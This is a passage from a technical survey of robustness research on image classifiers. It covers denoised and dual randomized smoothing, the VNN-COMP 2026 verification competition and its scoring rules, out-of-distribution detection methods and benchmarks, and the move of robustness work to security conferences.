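Certificates avoid the weak tests that inflated MeanSparse's scores, but in 2021 they either took a great deal of computation or were available only for small, inaccurate networks. Smoothing has since become much more accurate on ImageNet, mainly because researchers could use existing diffusion models. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by only a few points. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, ranked 13 tools in 2026, and the second-place tool was largely the work of an AI coding agent.

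### A denoiser in front of the classifier

For randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues had to train their base classifiers on noisy images, which reduced their accuracy on clean images. Denoised smoothing, from 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it to remove the noise. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also applies to the denoiser and classifier combined.

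The early denoisers were not very good. Diffusion models are much better, since they learn to make pictures by removing Gaussian noise, the same kind that smoothing adds. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model with a public ImageNet classifier and retrained neither. Each vote works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
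2. Find the stage of the diffusion process that has this much noise, and rescale the image to match.
3. Run the denoiser once to estimate the clean image.
4. Give the result to the ordinary classifier and record its label.

The votes then go into the same formula as before. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 budget of 0.5 reached 71%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues and a previous best of about 57%. Better attacks cannot lower this figure as they lowered DiffPure's, because the proof depends only on the vote shares and does not assume that the denoiser works well on attacked images.

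The gain came almost entirely from outside robustness research. Better image generators and better classifiers both raise certified accuracy without any new theory. But each of the many thousands of votes now requires running a large diffusion model.

### A different noise level for each image

A large, clear picture of a stop sign may stay recognizable under heavy noise, which allows a large certified radius, while a small, distant sign may be recognizable only under light noise. A developer who uses the same noise level σ for every image has to favor one kind of image over the other.

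Choosing σ separately for each image is difficult because an attacker's change to the image might also change σ. The proof compares votes before and after the attack, and it fails if they used different noise levels. Sun and colleagues proved that smoothing stays valid if σ is constant within the certified radius. Some earlier methods met this condition by storing regions around images they had already processed, so the result for one image could depend on which images came before it.

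Dual Randomized Smoothing uses smoothing twice. The first smoothed network picks the noise level σ from a short list and has a radius within which its choice cannot change. The second classifies the image with that σ and has its own radius. The final guarantee holds within the smaller of the two radii, and the two small chances of error add up.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods of this kind by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation per image than standard smoothing. In an extra training stage, the developer also estimates the certified radius of every training image at every noise level on the list.

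### Certificates with fewer runs of the network

Two papers from 2026 present ways to reduce the computation required. In one, Lin and colleagues introduce Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses derivatives to estimate how noise would affect the final scores, which gives an approximate probability distribution over the classes. The method then samples from that distribution, which takes very little computation, and puts the result into the usual radius formula.

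On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this reduced the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten. On two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the speedup reached 494 times. The classifier also needs no training on noisy images.

The approximation is the weak point because the statistical bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behavior under noise. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that the certificate is still valid. Their estimate treats the network as linear around the image, which is reasonable for small noise, but the noise in smoothing is far larger than the certified radius. Practitioners should therefore check the approximation on their own network before relying on these certificates.

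Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee instead. Their method, ProxC, replaces the computationally intensive certificate with a quick test, such as checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. They set λ using ordinary unlabeled images, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs both pass the test and have a label that an attacker has flipped.

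The attacker's changes make this harder to guarantee, because the images used to set λ have not been attacked. The smoothing theorem supplies a safety margin. For an l2 budget of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate of false approvals on noisy, unattacked images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7%, for the rate under attack to stay below 5%. The results on ImageNet at that budget were:

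| Method | Images approved | Network runs per image | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, small sample | 70.1% | 2,000 | for each image |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 51 | on average |
| ProxC, with smoothing for images it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | on average |

Fifty of the 51 runs go to choosing the label by majority vote, and the certificate itself takes one.

ProxC's guarantee is an average, so the errors can all fall on one kind of image. If a system handles 1,000 road signs, the guarantee allows 50 dangerous approvals, and all 50 could be stop signs. The guarantee also assumes that the attacked images are typical, but a real attacker can pick the images that are easiest to attack. ProxC therefore suits a service that screens millions of uploads and can tolerate some errors better than it suits a car.

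### Certified training and the gap to empirical results

The other route to certificates is certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University recently trained six such networks with MTL-IBP, which combines the error under an ordinary attack with the worst-case error from interval bounds. The developer chooses how much weight the interval bounds get, so the network has more freedom than with intervals alone. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the results of running a leading verifier on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each:

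| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

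At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues had certified 32.0% in 2018. Eight years of work on this kind of training have therefore added 3.5 points.

Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, do somewhat better at this budget. If no layer enlarges a change, measured by the largest change to any single value, then an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε moves each final score by at most ε. The attack cannot change the answer when the top score leads the next by more than 2ε. Checking this takes one run of the network and no statistics. SortNet, a 2022 design by Bohang Zhang and colleagues, certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with about 55% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the one-run method in Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison certified 35.0% at an l2 budget of 0.14, while smoothing certified 56.1% with 2,000 runs.

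The best empirical result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is far higher, at 73.71% on RobustBench and 74.97% outside it. Weak verifiers can explain little of the difference. As the last column of the table shows, the verifier left only 1.3% of images undecided for the standard network at 8/255, and even if all of those were robust, the network's true robust accuracy would be 36.8%. The network misclassifies 43% of images even without an attack. Networks that are easy to verify have so far been much less accurate than networks trained only to resist attacks.

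Nobody knows how much of the 74% a proof would confirm, because those networks are far beyond what verifiers can handle at this budget.

Verifiers matter more at the smaller perturbation budget, 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one there, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two. Kaulen argues that slow verification is becoming a major obstacle to better certified networks, since developers can't tell which network is better.

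### How the competition works

VNN-COMP measures how fast verifiers are improving. Its basic unit is an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the property might be that changing each pixel value by up to 3 never alters the network's classification of one road sign image. A verifier can report that the property holds or that it fails, and must supply a counterexample if it fails. A benchmark is a group of related instances.

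The organizers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

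In 2026 NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, answered 963 of the 1,080 instances in a text benchmark correctly and 86 incorrectly, and the penalty for incorrect answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth, by about one point.

Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does.

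| Year | Teams | Benchmarks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2023 | 7 | 10, plus 4 unscored | α,β-CROWN |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 8, of which 1 withdrew | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 11 | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN |

The first neural network verification competition took place in 2020, and α,β-CROWN first won in 2021, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. The French tool PyRAT came second in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and NeuralSAT came second in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

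Participation in VNN-COMP dropped in 2023, the year many robustness researchers took up chatbots, and recovered in 2026. Team counts this small can change for many reasons, so the drop is weak evidence of anything. The recovery is a little more informative because all seven tools ranked in 2025 returned and six others joined them. The 13 tools came from 11 teams, since Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities each entered two. The competition also ran a half-day session at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026 to teach newcomers how to take part.

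The competition's funding comes from different sources than most AI safety funding. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks (the maker of MATLAB), paid for the computing in 2026. The organizers also acknowledge grants from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, a DARPA program other than GARD, and the German Research Foundation.

### The winner

α,β-CROWN comes from a group led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, who also worked on the original CROWN. Its name refers to the adjustable slopes (α) and split multipliers (β) in its bounds. Later versions added extra constraints learned from cases already solved, and support for operations other than the ReLU. In 2025 the team added a way to discard parts of the input region that are already proved safe, which cut the running time by more than half on one control problem.

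In 2026 it scored 2,344 of 2,400 points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended track. It had the top score on all 17 regular benchmarks that its own team had not proposed, and lost points only on three of the seven that the team had proposed.

### A verifier written with an AI agent

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, far ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, a programming agent, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck uses most of the field's known techniques, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes and exact solvers, and adds a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new". Bak had already worked for years on nnenum, a verifier that finished eleventh in 2026.

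Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck's result is impressive for software that an agent wrote, but wrong answers can go undetected because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, they find out only when another tool produces a counterexample.

Some benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Vibecheck found 39 of them, reported 14 properties as true and left seven instances undecided, with no errors. It also answered all 100 instances correctly in a benchmark built from logic puzzles with known solutions. These results make a serious bug less likely. The organizers eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This would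 matter even more as agents write more of the verifiers.

### When is a counterexample real?

The organizers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026 because of rounding. Most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while a computer running it rounds at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Because this tolerance slightly changed the conditions being checked, one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly reported a counterexample that the rules accepted.

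Now the altered input must meet its conditions exactly. The organizers run it through the network with one fixed version of the software and check whether the output violates the property. If it does so exactly, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets 10 points, and any tool that said the property holds loses 150. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the submitting tool still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses any.

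Because of rounding, a tool might calculate a score for "speed limit" that is 0.00003 above the score for "stop", while the organizers' run puts it 0.00002 below. This probably doesn't mean that the tool was careless or that a rival that proved the sign safe was wrong. The new rule handles such cases sensibly, but it can't determine which answer is true of the network running in a real car, where the hardware may round differently again.

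### Images are the hardest subject left

VNN-COMP is no longer mainly about image classifiers. Sorting the 30 benchmarks of 2026 by subject, with some judgment in a few cases, gives:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Some tool solved every instance |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 9 | 3 |
| Control, such as aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control | 7 | 7 |
| Object detection and other image tasks | 4 | 2 |
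| Other uses, such as power grids, malware and aircraft maintenance | 6 | 5 |
| Artificial tests of the verifiers | 4 | 3 |

All seven control benchmarks are solved, but only a third of the image-classification benchmarks are. One reason is the number of inputs, which is at most six for the networks in the four regular control benchmarks. With five inputs, a verifier can halve the range of each, check the 32 resulting subproblems, and split further where needed. This is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

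Kaulen's benchmark of certified networks was the hardest. He deliberately included images that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in the competition. The best tools solved about 80% of the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 89% of the TinyImageNet benchmark.

The road-sign benchmark uses networks trained on German road signs, with most weights limited to +1 or −1 so that the networks can run on cheap hardware. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances. No tool proved a network robust on any sign, even though the smallest budget allowed each pixel value to change by only 1.

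On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. This is surprising because ACT finished tenth overall and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. ACT may have an excellent method for transformers or a bug. The benchmark can't show which, because its designers removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "holds" would also have scored 100%.

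Other benchmarks are too easy to be useful. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a minimal tool that runs PGD and then a basic version of CROWN. It solved 46% of all regular instances, including 149 of 150 in a malware benchmark. But on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it proved no instances robust and solved only those that PGD could break.

### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights and classifies full-size ImageNet pictures. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. Some of these are easier than they sound because they let the attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's neurons almost unaffected.

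Other image networks in the competition are much smaller. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and the vision transformers have at most 76,000. An ordinary base-size vision transformer has about 86 million, more than 1,000 times as many, and the smallest of the original LLaMA language models has about 7 billion. The competition's vision transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the budget for attacks on them is 1/255.

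Some verification researchers are trying to verify language models anyway. NeuralSAT's developers released early work in 2026 on bounding the outputs of GPT-style models. The closest benchmark in the competition is safeNLP, where a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer for every list of numbers in a box around the sentence and its computer-generated rewordings. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

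Control networks suit today's verifiers better. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 neurons each because the task needs no more, so a proof about one of them can be about a network of realistic size.

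## 2016 to 2026: detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag images that have no correct label on the classifier's list, such as a dog shown to a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Certificates and robust training are for images whose correct label is on the list. Researchers have proposed hundreds of OOD detection methods since 2016. In a 2023 comparison of 40 methods, the best scoring rule beat the first one by only about two points on the harder ImageNet tests. In 2025, critics argued that most OOD detection methods could never work reliably. Researchers still publish new ones, many for specific uses such as medical scans.

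### The first score

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as a score. If it falls below a threshold, the detector flags the image. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Here is how the score works on three images, with invented logits:

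| Image | Airplane | Cat | Truck | Largest probability | Log of Σ exp(fⱼ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 7 | 2 | 99% (cat) | 7.0 |
| Boat | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 55% (truck) | 3.1 |
| Dog | −3 | 3 | −2 | 99% (cat) | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 90%, the detector flags the boat but misses the dog. Each of the dog's logits is 4 lower than the corresponding logit for the cat, indicating little evidence for any class. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get the same probabilities, including 99% for "cat".

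Researchers use two main measures of a detector. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

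For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel's score had an AUROC of 95%. But its raw values were misleading. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on pure noise, but the detector still had an AUROC of 90% because real digits usually scored higher.

### Better scores and extra training

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

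pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

At T = 1000 an image's probabilities are nearly equal, and how images rank by their largest probability depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. This helps with familiar images that resemble two known classes. An airplane that looks a bit like a truck might have logits of 9, 0 and 8, which give a largest probability of 73% at T = 1. An unfamiliar image with logits of 2, −0.5 and −0.5 gets 86%. At T = 1000 the airplane scores higher, as it should. The dog and the cat in the table would still get exactly the same score.

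ODIN also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, the reverse of an FGSM attack. This tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, ODIN cut the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for cropped pictures from TinyImageNet. But Liang and colleagues tuned T and the size of the pixel change on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of unfamiliar images the classifier will receive has no such images to tune on.

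The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The last column of the table, −E, separates the dog from the cat. In a real example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their −E values were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six unfamiliar datasets, using energy instead of the softmax score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average false-positive rate from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, so it can exceed 90% even when a detector lets half of the unfamiliar images through.

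A third approach changes the training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the developer adds a large collection of unrelated images x′ and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them:

loss = L(x, correct label) + α · L(x′, equal probabilities)

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this cut the false-positive rate to 8.5%, and a version that trained on energy reached 3.3%.

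Other methods ignore the logits and measure distances between features, the numbers φ(x) in the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis score is

d(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ is now a matrix that describes how features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar images vary little. A simpler alternative, k-nearest neighbors, measures the distance to the closest training images.

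### When foreign images look more likely

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) undermined a seemingly more direct method, which was to train a generative model on the familiar images and flag any input to which it gave a low probability density p(x). Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed. For one type of model, the paper showed that the problem would persist whatever values the weights took.

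Even a perfect density model might not fix this. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its center, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away. A point at the center would therefore look very likely despite being unlike almost every real sample. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the principled score is a ratio of two densities, one for familiar and one for unfamiliar data. Computing it requires a model of the unfamiliar data, which the developer lacks.

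Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended results first published in 2022 that prove learning to detect OOD inputs is impossible in several settings. The wild cat mentioned earlier illustrates the problem. The training data is the same whether or not the classifier's owner counts the animal as a cat, so any fixed rule is wrong for some owners. Fang and colleagues add that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several of the negative results positive by letting the amount of data required vary from case to case. These theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they are little help in predicting how well a detector will work on a given problem.

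### Fixing the tests

Some of the apparent failures were errors in the test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) found that popular collections of "unfamiliar" images for ImageNet contained many ImageNet objects. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) notes that in some collections, more than half of the images did. If half of the supposedly unfamiliar images are really familiar, a perfect detector accepts them and is scored as having a 50% false-positive rate. *In or Out?* also introduced NINCO, a clean test set of 5,879 hand-checked images. Many detectors turned out to work better than people had thought, although many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple checks.

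Balachandran found the opposite mistake in a test on scanned documents. Office memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar, were still in the training data. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, worse than guessing, and rose to 91.1% after the model was retrained without memos. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that this mistake is common.

OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that first appeared in 2022, was meant to end such confusion, but its first version let outliers used in training overlap with the test classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, separated them, and gave developers a separate set of unfamiliar images for tuning. They also divided the tests into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD means other objects, and far-OOD means digits, textures and scenes. Some of the AUROC results were:

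| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability (2016) | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

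ASH, which removes or simplifies most of the signals in a late layer, is the best method here on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. ODIN did worse than the 2016 score on CIFAR-10, though it had once seemed far ahead there. The new tuning rules may not be the only reason, because the networks also differ from those in the original paper. OpenOOD also excludes some old test sets whose resized images had visible artifacts that made them easy to spot.

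Detection improved on far-OOD images, which differ greatly from the training data. In ImageNet tests with near-OOD images, which are more similar to the training data, the best result was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with heavily altered photographs. Outlier exposure has no ImageNet score because it is hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test images.

Zhang and colleagues then added blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of ImageNet objects to the familiar images. A good system should still classify these. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD, and the 2016 score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Many detectors evidently treat a blurred dog much as they treat an unknown animal. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) found the same weakness on CIFAR-10. Standard scores separated new classes from clean familiar images with an AUROC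 of at least 94%, but the AUROC was only 50% to 57% when the familiar images had altered lighting and color.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fix this problem. A classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the known classes, but detection requires determining whether the image belongs to any of them. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar kind of image and confident about an image unlike any known class.

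Both cases are common on ImageNet. Many of its photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models, the uncertainty scores had an average false-positive rate of over 60%. On a text classifier, the rate was over 90% for two datasets unlike its training data.

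Feature distances have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The training hadn't required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

To measure how much information the features contained, researchers trained a simple "oracle" classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. No linear score on those features can be expected to catch what the oracle misses. Even for a very large model trained on web-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard test set. Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they had no way to identify the features that mattered. Choosing the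 best features for a known set of unfamiliar images improved the Mahalanobis score's performance by over 10 points on average, but those features made detection worse on other datasets.

The usual remedies have the same weakness. Li and colleagues gave a network that recognized keyboards and porcupines a third class, "unknown", and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The network labeled bottles and cans "unknown" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved most detection results but reduced accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by over 10%. Combining many networks helps less as the training set grows, because their predictions become more similar, even on images that were not in the training data.

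Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters for detectors fitted on unfamiliar images. Researchers usually fit on half of a foreign dataset and test on the other half. Lee and Kang instead held out the whole dataset:

| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
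| Distance score with no fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets, and on CIFAR-100 not fitting it would have been better. Choosing a single setting on OpenOOD's separate tuning images did no harm, so the standard benchmark scores are not inflated in this way.

### Catching mistakes instead of novelty

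The best reply to Li and colleagues is to give the monitor a different goal. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, not by whether it recognizes new data. Doubt between known classes is then useful, because if a familiar image could be an airplane or a truck, the classifier may well get it wrong and a person should check it. A blurred photo of a dog needs no flag if the classifier labels it correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tested their score for this use, and on CIFAR-10 it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 93% of pairs.

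This is a good defense of confidence scores as filters that take little compute, but it doesn't help with a dog that a classifier calls a cat with 99% confidence. That prediction is wrong by either standard and the monitor accepts it, so Li and colleagues are right about the most dangerous case. Their three-class network is an extreme example, though, and they agree that training on many classes generally improves detection. A network that has learned to distinguish 100 dog breeds has features that a network trained on cats and trucks lacks.

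### Detection from a list of names

CLIP took this much further because it had trained on captioned images of a very wide range of subjects. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used it to detect unfamiliar images without any training images for the task. CLIP compares the image with a caption for each known class, as it does when classifying. A softmax turns the match scores into probabilities, and the detector flags the image if the highest probability is low.

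As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is essentially the 2016 score applied to a much better model. In their tests it clearly beat an ImageNet classifier of the same design on far-OOD images, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. DINOv2, trained on a huge image collection without labels, did better than the ImageNet classifier on both. *GP-Adapter* (2026) continues this line of work by adapting CLIP with a few example images per class.

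These models also changed what "out of distribution" means. If a user's list of labels leaves out "dog", a photo of a dog matches nothing on the list, but it still resembles CLIP's training data, which included many dogs. The user can fix this by adding the label. An image from a rare scanner may have a label on the list but look like very little in the training data. The user can't tell from a low score which of these has happened, and it is hard to check what a web-scale training set contained.

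Miyai and colleagues tried to clarify the terms in a survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). It covers five related problems that researchers had often studied separately, and concludes that two of them, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and anomaly detection, remain the main challenges. For models like CLIP, the most practical definition of an OOD input is one that belongs to none of the classes listed for the model. This definition makes the task clear, but it leaves out the original safety question of whether the model has learned enough about an input to be trusted with it.

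### New methods in 2026

Researchers still publish new methods. In October 2026, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposed another score and tested it on OpenOOD v1.5. In November, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presented a new form of outlier exposure, and *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) added theory. The benchmark and the basic ideas are years old, and some of the leading researchers have been in the field for years. Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison co-wrote the papers on ODIN, the energy score, the learnability theorems, OpenOOD v1.5 and the 2022 detector based on CLIP. Li's funding for OpenOOD came partly from the US Air Force, the Navy, the National Science Foundation, Google and Meta.

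Much of the recent work adapts these ideas to particular uses. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) deals with systems that find several objects in one picture, and *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) deals with tissue slides. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on plant diseases. It sets the energy thresholds for training from its own plant images because there was little reason to expect the original paper's values to carry over.

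Such studies also test the critics' argument outside the standard datasets. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven medical and industrial benchmarks. The methods tended to detect a foreign mark, such as ink on a skin photograph, more easily when its color resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to examine. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that detection on fetal ultrasound scans depended on which task the classifier had learned. Both results fit the airplane, cat and truck experiment, since a classifier keeps the information its task requires and may discard information that would have revealed an unfamiliar input. A hospital that wants to catch ink marks or images from the wrong scanner therefore has to test detectors on those directly,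 because a good score on ImageNet is little evidence that a detector will catch them.

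## 2023 to 2026: robustness papers at security conferences

Activity on image-robustness leaderboards may have slowed because the research moved from machine-learning conferences to security ones, but the security conferences' programs offer little evidence of this. SaTML, a new conference, published a fair amount of image research in 2023, but security researchers then turned to language models too.

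Security venues had already published robustness research before 2023. Carlini and Wagner presented their attacks on ten detection methods at AISec, a security workshop, in 2017. Lecuyer and colleagues presented the first certified ImageNet classifier at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

### How the two communities judge a paper

Machine-learning reviewers mostly ask whether a result is new and whether the evidence supports it. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) gives its "Featured" mark to contributions that are novel, clearly explained and well supported by evidence, theory or analysis, according to TMLR's *Accepted papers*. A paper can meet that standard without describing a plausible attacker. NDSS, one of the main security conferences, is for people interested in practical network security and focuses on "actual system design and implementation",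 according to NSRC's *NDSS Symposium 2026*.

Two papers from the same day of SaTML 2026, both listed in SaTML's *Program*, show the difference. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang selected or generated a small set of extra images for adversarial training, focusing on ones near the classifier's decision boundary but including others to avoid overfitting. This gave almost the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times less extra data and about a quarter of the running time. A reviewer can judge this result from the benchmark figures without considering who might attack the classifier or why.

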